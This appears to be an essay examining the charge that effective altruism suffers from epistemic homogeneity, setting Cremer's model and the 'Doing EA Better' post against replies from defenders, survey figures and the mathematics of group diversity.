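# The charge of epistemic homogeneity in effective altruism

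## What the critics charge and why

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people and organisations that try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. The name dates from 2011, when the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Some of the movement's work is research into which problems are worst and which charities help most per dollar, and some is acting on the results, usually through donations or career choices. The Centre's *CEA press kit* lists the main causes as global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. It reports that global health received more than 60% of the grant money from associated organisations from 2012 to 2023.

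EA has no formal membership or head office, but a few organisations control most of its money. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Just over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a tally of the money moved by such groups in 2025, lists the charity evaluator GiveWell next at about $490 million and Founders Pledge at about $180 million. Sam Bankman-Fried lost his fortune in November 2022, when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He had been one of the movement's leading backers and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud, as Pollard recounts in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes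 for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Critics, many of them members, charge that people in EA are too alike in background, training and outlook, and that hiring for shared values keeps them that way. They are complaining of epistemic homogeneity, which is similarity in what a group's members know, assume and count as good reasoning. Members of such a group tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling their opinions does not cancel out errors that all lean in the same direction.

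The fullest statement of the charge is *Doing EA Better*, a post of over 20,000 words that about ten anonymous members published on the movement's online forum in January 2023. They began discussing it in the summer of 2022 and had written most of it before FTX failed, though they think the scandal strengthened their case. Most of them work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, and most of their examples come from that field. In a footnote they say that their points fit this side of the movement far better than its work on poverty and animals. This is a large concession, because most of the grant money had gone to poverty and animals. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They do not all agree with every point, and some of their claims rest on personal experience and have no citation.

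### Demographic and cognitive diversity

"Diversity" has two meanings in this dispute. Demographic diversity is variety in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality. Cognitive diversity is variety in knowledge, methods, assumptions and ways of approaching a problem. The charge of epistemic homogeneity concerns cognitive diversity, which is much harder to measure than demographic diversity because people cannot easily report in a survey assumptions they have never noticed making.

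Critics read demographic sameness as a sign of cognitive sameness. They reason that different lives teach people different things, so a group drawn from one class and one part of the world will lack what others have learned. This inference is reasonable but loose. Two graduates of the same Oxford philosophy course may think alike even if they come from different countries, while two white men in their thirties, one an economist and the other an anthropologist, may agree on very little. *Doing EA Better* mostly doesn't separate demographic from cognitive diversity. It cites research on collective intelligence and recommends diversity along essentially all dimensions, including cultural background, professional training, cognitive style and age. But it also proposes a survey of cognitive diversity within EA, which suggests that it had no good measurement of its main concern to draw on.

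### Cremer's feedback model

Much of the reasoning comes from an earlier essay, "Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists", by Carla Zoe Cremer, who later co-wrote a paper criticising the movement's approach to existential risk. Cremer distinguished the two kinds of diversity and thought demographic diversity was only "probably indicative" of the other. She wrote from her own experience of EA between 2015 and 2020.

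Value-alignment, in EA usage, is how far a person shares the movement's values and outlook, and is distinct from the technical problem of aligning AI systems. Cremer looked for a public definition and found none. Central organisations used the word loosely to mean supporting EA, sharing a general worldview, or working on the most important problems. She guesses that it works as a threshold. A person adopts the usual priorities, methods, diet, donation habits and jokes, and past some unstated number of these counts as aligned. An aligned person can argue over details and even earn credit for it, since critical thinking is one of the norms, but disagreeing about fundamentals makes people suspect that the person is not aligned.

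Her argument starts from the sensible premise that agreement saves time, which matters to members of EA because they want to do the most good per dollar and per hour. Colleagues who share a worldview can work on a project without repeatedly debating basics such as the scientific method. Organisations therefore prefer people who agree with them, even when they aren't prejudiced against those who don't.

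That preference then reinforces itself. The people who award grants and jobs at the central organisations started with similar degrees and philosophical views, and they move among the same few employers. When they look for promising applicants, they tend to pick people who think like them, and those recruits go on to judge the next round of applicants.

Once the movement has a recognisable type of member, people who fit it apply and others leave or never join. Some dissenters stay but keep quiet. Cremer attributes much of this silence to the movement's regard for intelligence. Members see leading figures as exceptionally clever, so a member puzzled by a leader's decision has to wonder whether she disagrees with it or has failed to understand it, and she risks looking slow if she asks. Outside critics have a harder time still. Insiders will properly investigate an outside objection only if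 one of them finds it plausible enough to ask for the time and money, and a uniform group contains fewer people who would.

As a result, errors go uncorrected, even if everyone acts in good faith. Cremer assumes that EA will make mistakes, because nobody yet knows what the best future looks like or how to reach it, so the movement's success depends on noticing its mistakes. She thinks EA may have mistaken efficiency for effectiveness, moving quickly towards intermediate goals while losing the people who might say that the goals are wrong.

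Cremer also explains which errors survive. Explicit assumptions are ones that a group has examined and consciously agreed on; EA's main one is that people should maximise the expected value of their actions. Obscure assumptions have escaped that examination and are either implicit or mute. Believers know that an implicit assumption is optional but have never properly looked into it. Cremer suggests that EA's implicit assumptions include faith in technical fixes, in the supreme usefulness of intelligence and in change led by elites. A mute assumption is one that believers do not recognise as an assumption at all. Ordinary debate does little to expose it because nobody present sees anything to debate. It comes to light when someone who does not share it objects strongly enough to force an inquiry, and hiring for agreement tends to exclude such people.

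Cremer said she did not know how much of this happens in EA. She had membership surveys, in which 81% of respondents in 2019 favoured consequentialism (judging acts by their results), compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate poll. She called the data on wider cognitive diversity sparse, and she knew of no figures on how staff moved between EA organisations. She gave two possible explanations for the survey gap. Consequentialism may be correct and EA's members may have worked that out, or selection, shared reading and groupthink may have pushed them towards the same view. Her model cannot distinguish between these explanations, though records of who applied, who was hired and who left might. She also accepted that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, and asked for an attempt to find the right amount.

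### What the 2023 post adds

*Doing EA Better* adopts this mechanism and specifies the people and beliefs involved. It describes the average member as very easy to imagine. He is a white man between twenty and forty who grew up in a well-off North American or Western European home and studied a subject such as economics, computer science, mathematics or analytic philosophy at an elite university. He is a utilitarian, a centrist and an atheist. As a teenager he spent time on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, and he now wears EA hoodies and drinks Huel, a powdered meal replacement. The paper calls him Sam, since there is a fair chance that this is his name. Several of its authors admit to fitting the description.

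As evidence, this description is a caricature, and it mixes traits that differ greatly in importance. Wearing a hoodie does not make someone misjudge a risk. A shared degree subject and reading list matter more, because they determine which arguments people have encountered.

The list of beliefs is more useful. When people in EA call someone value-aligned, the authors say, they rarely mean just that the person wants to do the most good. They mean that the person subscribes to "EA orthodoxy", the critics' name for a package of views that they say EA's core institutions share and promote. It includes:

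- effective altruism itself, the aim of doing the most good possible
- longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present, or even the key one
- utilitarianism, usually the "total" kind, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them
- reasoning habits from the rationalist community around LessWrong, above all giving each belief a numerical probability and revising it as evidence comes in
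- a liberal and technocratic style of philanthropy
- a "Whig" view of history, as a story of progress
- the ITN framework, which ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness
- the "Techno-Utopian Approach" to existential risk, which measures catastrophe by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future and handles each danger as a separate problem with its own probability

A person could accept the first item and reject all the others. The Centre for Effective Altruism agrees on this point. Its press kit says that EA is not the same as longtermism or utilitarianism, and that many people involved reject longtermism. The dispute is about practice. If the critics are right, an interviewer may believe he is checking whether a candidate wants to do good when he is actually checking whether the candidate accepts every item. The critics have no hiring records to prove this and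 rely on their long experience of how colleagues use the word.

The same goes for their account of recruitment. They say that EA organisations often choose highly aligned but inexperienced people over outside experts, that university outreach targets places full of Sams, and that they have more than once heard grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not value-aligned enough. Funding makes the problem worse, because the funders are few and closely connected, which gives applicants good reason to shelve any project that might look like a "deep critique". By this they mean criticism of the movement's basic assumptions or leading figures, as opposed to technical corrections. They give few numbers here, but they do report that six Open Philanthropy staff members, roughly a tenth, had previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This confirms some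 of the movement between organisations that Cremer described, but it does not show that better candidates lost out.

*Doing EA Better* argues that EA tolerates homogeneity, despite its interest in good reasoning, because it sees reasoning as something individuals do. Its members train themselves against bias, and they tend to think of intellectual ability as a single quantity that some people have more of. On that view, the best team is the one with the most able members, and variety adds nothing. In the paper's view, a group's make-up and customs matter more than its members' training.

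EA's work on moral uncertainty is a partial substitute for variety, because each person is meant to give some weight to ethical theories they do not hold. The critics like this work but say that a community of utilitarians who each try to keep every other viewpoint in mind cannot replace a community whose members hold those viewpoints. Cremer's idea of mute assumptions helps explain why. People can rehearse only the objections they have heard or can invent, and they are likely to invent ones they can answer. This point is stronger when the absent person would bring knowledge, such as that gained from ten years in another profession, than when they would bring only a different verdict on arguments everybody has already read.

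The critics also argue that homogeneity does more harm in the study of existential risk than elsewhere, because researchers there get almost no results to test their theories against. A charity that fights malaria can count cases afterwards, and the count will show that a theory is bad no matter how many people believe it. Researchers on human extinction cannot tell whether they have found the best approach, or even what the range of possible approaches is. If they settle early on a few methods, they will have little evidence to show whether they chose the wrong ones.

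### The example of disaster risk reduction

The most concrete blind spot the critics describe involves disaster risk reduction, the study of why events such as floods and eruptions do the damage they do and how to lessen it. By their account, existential-risk researchers in EA start from hazards. These researchers list the things that could destroy humanity, with AI and engineered pandemics at the top and nuclear war and climate change some way below, and estimate the probability that each will cause an existential catastrophe within a given period. People then work on each hazard separately, mostly by technical means. Conditions that would make any of these disasters worse go into a general category of "risk factors", which gets less attention.

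According to *Doing EA Better*, disaster researchers gave up this hazard-centred method decades ago. Their introductory courses distinguish three terms that EA tends to blur. A hazard is a specific potential cause of harm, such as a volcano. Vulnerability is anything about people and their systems that makes them susceptible to that harm, such as flimsy housing or a food supply that depends on one port. Risk is the potential for harm, which depends on the hazard, the vulnerability and the number of people in the hazard's path. The same eruption can therefore cause a famine in one country but only minor disruption in another.

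Starting from vulnerability leads to different work. Someone studying hazards asks how likely an engineered pandemic is and how to stop anyone from causing one, while someone studying vulnerability asks why a pandemic would bring down the food supply, and may find that a war or an eruption would do so by the same route. She then looks for spare capacity, alternative suppliers and ways of dividing a system so that one failure does not spread. Those measures help against several hazards at once, including hazards that nobody has thought of and whose probability nobody can therefore estimate. The approach also directs attention to cascades, in which one failure sets off others. The critics cite work by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole on volcanoes as a neglected source of cascading catastrophe.

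The critics say EA never engaged with this literature, even to reject it. They know of one young member with a background in disaster risk reduction who showed an interest in existential risk and was repeatedly told by others in EA to leave the field and go into AI alignment. They make a similar point about Futures Studies. Its practitioners saw the limits of long-range numerical forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s and now supplement or replace it with scenario planning and wargames, while EA relies heavily on forecasts.

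"Never" is probably too strong for a movement of thousands, and the post contains no count of citations or syllabuses to support it. It is also unclear how far the lesson carries over, because disaster research grew up around events that recur and that most people survive. A sturdier food system would help greatly in a pandemic that kills one person in ten, but against a danger that could overwhelm any defence, prevention may be the only option. The critics partly accept this. They agree that working on one particular hazard may sometimes be the best way to reduce risk, but they want a detailed assessment to show this first, and they think the presumption should run strongly against it. A reader could side with EA on the substance and still find the narrower complaint troubling, because if the critics have the history right, the movement settled on its method without hearing from the people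 who had tried it and given it up.

### The proposed reforms

*Doing EA Better* ends with a long list of suggestions, some borrowed from Cremer, offered as a start to discussion. It recommends that EA institutions hire for diversity of discipline, profession, personal background, philosophy and politics. Earlier involvement in EA should not be a condition for a job, as long as the applicant cares about doing the most good. For mid-level and senior research posts, organisations should favour subject specialists, even over prominent or highly aligned members of EA. They should also seek out people with unorthodox views, so that a team has a devil's advocate who believes the opposing case.

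The proposals on grantmaking go further. Under them, grantmakers would come from a much wider range of opinion and would pay for deep critiques. The big funding bodies would split into smaller independent ones within three years. Within five years, EA institutions would halve their reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires, and groups would take over funding decisions from the present committees, starting with small experimental pots in a safe cause area and giving subject experts due weight. A more tentative proposal is to distribute a share of the money by lottery after removing the worst applications. Part of the reasoning is that nobody can calculate the best use of money under deep uncertainty, so several funders with different methods are safer than one funder with a single estimate.

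The authors want reading lists to contain the best work on a topic, whoever wrote it. They say current lists lean on a handful of EA thinkers and on forum posts. For important decisions and teaching materials, they want EA to rely on peer-reviewed research and reserve blog posts for opening a discussion. They say red teams, groups whose task is to find the faults in a plan, should be paid, have a mix of outlooks, and include people who have left EA or never belonged to it. The judges of criticism contests should be just as mixed. The authors also want institutions to have a clear procedure within six months for using red teams' findings in their decisions.

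The authors write that diversity should have limits, because people need some similarity of belief to work together. They see no immediate danger of EA having too much diversity, and they do not say how much would be too much.

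## What defenders of effective altruism reply

Few defenders of EA deny that its members are alike. In *My Disagreements With "Doing EA Better"* (2023), the blogger Ozy Brennan disliked the post *Doing EA Better* immensely but agreed with about 30% of it, including its calls for more diversity, more outside experts and less deference to leaders. John Halstead, a researcher who had worked at a central EA organisation, was more hostile. He posted a long rebuttal in the comments under *Doing EA Better*, and the anonymous critics answered it point by point.

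### The portrait of the average member

The EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire for people involved in the movement, is the best check on the critics' portrait of "Sam". Its 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents. Men made up 68.8% and women 26.3%, and most of the rest were non-binary. Three-quarters were white and 10.3% Asian, and the average age was 32.4. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25, and almost 80% one in the top 200. Respondents named Oxford most often, followed by Cambridge and Harvard.

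The caricature is roughly right about sex, ethnicity, age and education, though it fits fewer people than it seems to. Based on those percentages, white men could be anywhere from about 44% to 69% of respondents, and each further trait in the description excludes some of them. It is wrong about politics, since Sam is a centrist, while 70% of respondents leaned left, 11.9% chose the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The caricature also includes vegan ready-meals. About a quarter of respondents were vegan, and about a quarter ate everything.

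Some of this is changing slowly. Men's share fell from 75.9% in 2014 to 67.9% in 2018 and has stayed near that level since, with a small rise between 2022 and 2024. Recent joiners include more women and fewer white people than earlier ones. The higher share of women could reflect better recruitment, or women leaving sooner than men. The median age rose from 25 to 31 in ten years. Recent joiners were about 28 on average when they first got involved, older than the undergraduates usually associated with EA outreach.

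Nobody knows how well the respondents represent EA, because nobody has a list of its members. The survey team suspects that less involved people are less likely to answer. The number answering the gender question fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a small shift in percentages may only reflect who stopped responding. The published totals give every respondent equal weight, so they reveal little about grantmakers and directors, whose similarity to one another matters most in Cremer's model.

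Uniformity is harder to dispute in ethics. The 2019 survey, from which Cremer took her figure of 81% for consequentialism, found that 3% favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and 7% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Among professional philosophers, 25% favoured deontology and 18% virtue ethics. Support for consequentialism in EA was 69% in 2014 and 2015 and 64% in 2017. It was high from the start and did not show the steady rise one might expect from Cremer's feedback loop, though four surveys with different respondents are a weak test of that.

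Brennan objected less to the numbers than to the portrait's omissions. Many members are bisexual, and Brennan estimates that trans women are about forty times as common in EA as in the general population. Telling members of a minority that people like them don't exist in the movement is a poor way to attract more of them. Brennan also called it anti-Semitic to describe the average member of a movement with so many Jews as "culturally protestant". Two Jewish commenters disagreed with that charge when the critics reposted the passage as *We are incredibly homogenous* (2023). In *Continuing the discourse on "Doing EA Better"* (2023), two other forum members, Ansgar and Emil, replied that the critics had described an average, which is compatible with any number of exceptions, and had passed no judgement on most of the traits. The omission was careless, but correcting it would do little to answer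 the main charge, because a bisexual woman with Sam's degree and reading list has had most of the same training.

Brennan's point about the animal welfare wing is better. Brennan says its advocates are far more likely to be women than people working on existential risk are, and that the vast majority do not fit the well-off, English-speaking, elite-university mould. The wing has a long tradition of outreach in poorer countries, and some of its charities, such as Dharma Voices for Animals, hire only there. Its habits of thought differ too. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, publishes no numerical estimates of their cost-effectiveness because it thinks the uncertainty would make them misleading.

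Brennan gives no head counts, and the critics had already said their points applied best to existential risk. Still, if the description is right, people can set out to do the most good without becoming a homogeneous group. Ansgar and Emil welcomed the example but used it against Brennan, arguing that if one wing of EA can avoid homogeneity, the others should follow it. They also worried that animal welfare was losing money and standing to longtermism.

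### Political variety and shared beliefs

Halstead disputed the claim in *Doing EA Better* that groups benefit from diversity along "essentially all dimensions". He observed that people who say this seldom ask for more Trump supporters, religious fundamentalists or people without formal education, all of whom are common in the world but rare in EA. The critics conceded that the phrase was an overstatement and apologised for sloppy writing. Halstead then asked which dimensions they did want, and whether they wanted diversity only where it would move EA to the left.

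Brennan also suspected that the critics' real complaint is that EA's political views are wrong, and thought it dishonest to present that as a plea for inclusion. As a test case, Brennan imagined Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer, posting an essay arguing that the top cause was fighting wokeness. The critics would probably not celebrate the added diversity, and Brennan wouldn't either.

The critics answered that few of them accepted Halstead's label of left-wing environmentalism and that the vast majority of their claims had nothing to do with it. Their own list of reforms sits awkwardly with this reply, because they call for variety of political belief in general, but the neglected outlooks they name include postcolonial critiques of Western academia and indigenous worldviews. The survey shows the widest political gap on the right. The survey team could not match 77% of the left-wing respondents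 from 2022 to anyone in the 2024 survey, compared with 73% of the centre-left, 74% of the centrists, 85% of the centre-right and 83% of the right. The centre-right and right groups had only 61 and 18 members, and some of the missing respondents may have skipped the later survey, but these figures show no sign of an exodus of leftists.

Recruiting for demographic variety might not make the movement more politically varied. One forum commenter cited American figures in which white men with degrees split almost evenly between the parties, 48% Democratic to 46% Republican, while women with degrees split 65% to 30% and black Americans 83% to 10%. Another replied that party labels hide many differences in views, since black Democrats are half as likely as white ones to call themselves liberal, and that members from Ghana would bring political views unfamiliar in Silicon Valley. A forum moderator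 gave the example of a user from Uganda who had argued that homosexuality should be a crime, which is a mainstream opinion there.

The suspicion looks well founded on politics, but it does not refute the argument about disciplines. A specialist in disaster risk reduction could bring knowledge that EA lacks, whatever her party, and most of the critics' points about methods would still hold if they removed the word "political" from their list.

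Halstead also argued that the critics object only to alignment on priorities they reject, not to value-alignment itself. If the movement's approach to existential risk is correct, he argued, then agreeing on it is good. Brennan said much the same about other shared beliefs. Brennan thinks that buying animal products usually supports an industry that tortures animals and that God does not exist, and so was glad that EA had broadly settled both questions.

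Ansgar and Emil, both agnostic atheists, disagreed with Brennan about religion. They pointed out that Dharma Voices for Animals, one of Brennan's examples of success, is led by Buddhists. Ansgar added that talking to Christians in EA had given him useful insights into infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. They also asked how a group could discover that one of its beliefs is false after cutting itself off from everyone who disagrees.

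Brennan is right that agreement is not a fault in itself. Astronomers, for example, agree about the orbit of Mars. But agreement is good evidence only when people have reached it independently or can check it against something outside the group. People can check claims about conditions on a factory farm by visiting one, but they can't check consequentialism, or the best method for preventing extinction, that way. On such questions, members of a group would say "we agree because it's true" whether or not it was true.

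### Hiring for shared values

Halstead's case for hiring aligned people rests partly on experience. He had worked in organisations that mixed members of EA with others, and he found that, other things being equal, the mixture made the work much harder. He argued that colleagues will struggle to get anything done together if one thinks that stopping AI progress would be good and another thinks it would be bad, or if they disagree in the same way about speeding up research on virus synthesis. A shared wish to do good won't settle such disputes, so colleagues also need to agree on some concrete questions.

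Brennan added that every movement holds more beliefs than its slogan states. Feminism describes itself as the idea that women are people, but a feminist organisation may reasonably turn down an applicant who agrees with that and also thinks gender roles are good. A movement staffed by people who rejected its outlook would become a generic charity, of which there are already many.

In their reply under *Doing EA Better*, the critics accepted that there is a balance to strike. But they said EA leans much too far towards agreement and conceals this behind neutral-sounding words. They also said it shuts out valuable people and projects, especially in existential risk, where they said its money goes almost exclusively to one approach. Ansgar and Emil did not object to ideologies as such, but thought people should know their own well enough to see what it hides from them. Emil had joined EA because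 he believed people with somewhat different ideologies could work together in it.

The two sides are closer on staffing than their tone suggests. Brennan agrees that EA relies too heavily on brilliant, inexperienced generalists and should reach out more to specialists. In a forum discussion about charity boards, a defender of value-alignment wanted most board members to be strongly committed to acting on EA's values, because the board has legal control. The same defender wanted EA to try much harder to draw on operational skills from outside. An organisation could follow that advice by keeping a committed board and hiring an epidemiologist with no ties to EA. Doing so would not meet the critics' demand that grantmakers and others in power hold more varied views.

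The critics' plan for collective funding decisions has a related problem. Halstead noted that a vote among EA's members would give control of the money to the same narrow group the critics complain about. Moskovitz, whose fortune was at stake, wrote in a comment Brennan quotes that he had seriously considered such a scheme but could not find a way to define the electorate that would resist bad actors and organised voting blocs. The critics replied under *Doing EA Better* that they had never proposed an open vote. They suggested that people might qualify through years of donations or work in EA, and that an assembly chosen by lot might decide how to spend part of one fund. They described these qualifications as a costly signal of alignment. Such requirements would deter impostors but also exclude most of the outsiders whose views the critics want to bring in.

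There is little evidence about actual hiring. *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* takes the critics' side in its title. One commenter on it had wanted Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several EA projects, to hire more outside experts. He listed its major problems and whether experts from outside EA had helped, and was dismayed by the result. Another commenter, who had sat on hiring panels elsewhere in EA, rejected the idea that unconscious bias explains the movement's make-up. He said the bias he had seen was explicit and was against the typical EA demographic. Both accounts are single anecdotes, of the same quality as the critics' own.

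Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations that build the EA community. When asked which skills EA most needed to recruit over the next five years, they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7 and philosophical training 3.0. They rated good judgement, altruism and honesty above analytical intelligence. The statement about AI safety they agreed with most strongly was that the field should include many more people who are not into EA. In a separate survey of other EA organisations, most of the seven respondents thought that junior and senior staff needed no more than a basic knowledge of EA.

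These answers don't suggest that the respondents were looking for more Sams. But Rethink Priorities strongly advised against generalising from the seven, and the 25 had half an hour for difficult questions and were invited partly for their expertise in branding and funding. The survey also didn't test what the critics want to know, which is how much alignment an employer would give up to get an expert. The researchers asked how valuable recruits from various groups would be, but told respondents to assume that each recruit was about as aligned and engaged as a typical attendee of EA's main conferences. Records of applicants and hires would be better evidence of that trade-off than any opinion survey.

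### Criticism and its costs

Critics who say that EA shuts out dissent mainly cite Cremer's own experience. At the end of 2021 she and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer described the paper's reception in an accompanying post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). By her account, the published text was version 28 and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers disagreed fair-mindedly, while others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some senior scholars told them that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. She wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. *Doing EA Better*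 adds that the dispute caused conflict at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for much of 2021.

Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and funders soon told her that they were not. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, said it was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas. Brennan doubted that any comparable movement would respond so generously.

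Ansgar and Emil noticed that the support arrived only after publication, though the authors had needed it earlier, while they were still unsure of themselves. The assurances also address only part of what Cremer described. In her account, intermediaries guessed what funders would dislike and acted on those guesses, without any funder threatening anyone. They can keep doing this even if the funders are sincere.

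Halstead was not convinced that EA had much of a chilling effect on criticism. He had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp got the reception they described. He and a colleague had argued that EA had spent most of its money very badly, and the movement had rewarded them for it. It had also rewarded Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a teenager, for attacking EA views on economic growth. Halstead found it circular to publish under a pseudonym and then cite it as proof that people need one. The critics replied under *Doing EA Better* that a well-known researcher with mostly orthodox views was badly placed to judge, and that a chilling effect leaves few examples because deterred work never appears.

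That reply may be true, but it makes the charge very hard to test, since a shortage of suppressed papers would be consistent with either a severe chilling effect or none. An anonymous survey asking members what they had decided against writing would help, as would comparing how grantmakers treat equally good proposals that support or attack their assumptions. For now there is testimony on both sides. Cremer reported private thanks from many people who would not have dared to write such a paper. But *Doing EA Better* reached 261 points on the EA Forum, even though, according to the post, the forum gives established users up to sixteen times the voting power of others and hides unpopular comments.

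One commenter on *Democratising Risk* thought the paper tried to cover too much and asserted conclusions it should have argued for. He said funders are entitled to turn down weak criticism, but that people who hold the prevailing view have difficulty telling whether a criticism is wrong or just challenges that view. Brennan pointed out that grantmakers usually come to agree with arguments they find convincing, so even honest ones end up mostly funding work they agree with. They may be sincere when they call a critique "poorly argued". Brennan advised fundamental critics to find another source of income, and was also open to arrangements like academic tenure. Ansgar and Emil were unimpressed by the observation that grants have always worked this way, because EA is supposed to ask what would work best.

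### Whether inviting criticism is enough

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruism, argues in *Getting it right* (2026) that the movement handles criticism remarkably well. He begins with a theory of what reasoning is for, quoting Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason*. Mercier and Sperber hold that people reason largely to produce arguments for what they or their communities already believe. On this view, a person reasoning alone should be unreliable. She will find support for her own side, miss the objections, and think better of herself than the evidence allows.

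According to this theory, groups can do better because people are better at recognising a good argument from someone else than at finding the flaws in their own. If members start with different views, one may happen to hold the right answer and will argue hard for it. The others, or at least the onlookers, can then see that the argument is good. Thorstad concludes that the group must be diverse, since like-minded people talk each other into more confident and more extreme positions, and that its members must be free to disagree in public.

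Thorstad then lists what EA does to meet them. Posts on the EA Forum have discussed his work at least 115 times. The forum ran a $120,000 contest for criticism in 2022, and Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 contest in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. When Thorstad asked the grantmaker Manifund to support his critical blog, it awarded him twice what he had requested, within a day. He admits that some critics feel badly treated but thinks internal critics are treated well compared with those in other communities. His experience is good evidence that a persistent critic can get funding and attention, but weaker evidence about people who gave up earlier or whose criticism the movement liked less.

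The theory also helps with the dispute over hiring. In the passage Thorstad quotes, Mercier and Sperber write that discussion usually helps when people have different ideas and a common goal, but tends to deepen their differences when they lack a common goal. Halstead defends the common goal, while the critics want different ideas. A team whose members all want to do the most good, but disagree about utilitarianism or how to study disasters, would have both.

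Contests can supply part of this without changes in hiring. If people argue best for what they believe, a sincere outsider will make a stronger case than a colleague told to play devil's advocate, and prize money can attract such outsiders. But the theory also assumes listeners who can recognise a good argument, and in a contest the listeners are the judges. *Doing EA Better* cites a pseudonymous entry to the 2022 contest that warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, which proves little by itself because good entries lose for many reasons, but judges who share the assumption under attack are the most likely to underrate the attack. This is a good reason to adopt the critics' proposal for mixed judging panels.

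An essayist can also object only to plans she knows about, and usually only once. A colleague with different training can object while the plan is still a draft, and again a month later when it starts to go wrong. Contests cost little, and EA deserves credit for running them. But Thorstad himself treats diversity and open disagreement as separate requirements, and nearly all his evidence concerns open disagreement.

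## What research on diverse groups shows

The complaint about homogeneity rests on the claim that diversity is one of the main predictors of a group's collective intelligence, which *Doing EA Better* supports by citing research. Halstead, who had looked into some of this research, replied that much of it is poor and that some of it suggests the opposite. He cited one paper that attributed group performance mainly to the intelligence of individual members, and another that listed the drawbacks of diverse teams. Ozy Brennan, in *My Disagreements With "Doing EA Better"*, called the evidence mixed and "rife with publication bias", meaning that studies with certain results are more likely to be published.

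The critics withdrew their phrase "essentially all dimensions" and agreed that the literature is mixed, though they said they had relied on two recent summaries of it. It therefore remains unclear which kinds of diversity help, and how much.

### Averages and shared errors

The simplest argument for variety is a piece of algebra. Suppose several people estimate a quantity and someone averages their guesses. Each person's error has two parts: the gap between her guess and the group's average, and the gap between that average and the truth. Square the errors, take the mean over everyone, and the cross terms cancel, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The result is the diversity prediction identity:

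squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

Here are three groups estimating a quantity whose true value is 20.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error of individuals | Variance of guesses | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 32 | 30 | 102.67 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 5, 20, 41 | 22 | 222 | 218 | 4 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 166.67 | 66.67 | 100 |

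The people guessing 5, 20 and 41 are on average much worse than those guessing 28, 30 and 32, yet their average is far closer to the true answer of 20 because one guess is too low and another too high. The group guessing 20, 30 and 40 gains nothing from its variety because no guess below 20 offsets the 30 and the 40.

Variety therefore helps only when errors offset one another. Suppose a fourth person joins the group that guessed 28, 30 and 32. A guess of 12 would add as much variance as a guess of 48, since both are 18 away from the group's average. But the 12 would cut the squared error of the average from 100 to about 30, while the 48 would raise it to about 210. The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that people who cite the identity overlook the different roles of ability and diversity in it. If every individual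 is accurate, the average must be accurate too, but no amount of variance guarantees an accurate average.

A second formula shows what shared errors cost. Take n people whose guesses are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many questions. Each person's error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the group's average is then:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

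If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/n, so the variance for a hundred people is a hundredth of the variance for one person. If r is 0.5, the variance for a hundred people is 0.505s², about the same as for two independent people. A thousand people would still be equivalent to about two. If r is 0.1, a hundred people are equivalent to about nine independent people.

This is the critics' best mathematical support, and it applies most strongly to large groups. Once a movement has thousands of members, another member with the same errors adds almost nothing, whereas lowering the correlation between members' errors could add a lot. The formula can also overstate the group's accuracy because it assumes no common bias. If everybody errs in the same direction, as in the group that guessed 28, 30 and 32, averaging does not reduce that bias.

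But the formula also favours expertise. At a correlation of 0.5, a single specialist whose error variance is half of everyone else's would be slightly more accurate than the average of the hundred. Nobody has measured this correlation for EA. It presumably varies by question, and would be lower for the price of a bed net than for the value of the far future.

### The Hong–Page model

Averaging suits questions with numerical answers, such as the cost of saving a life or the probability of an AI catastrophe. But much of a movement's work is searching for good plans, which can't be averaged. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to superadditivity, meaning that people with different tools can achieve more together than their separate efforts would suggest.

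Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page built a model of group problem solving in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. They summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

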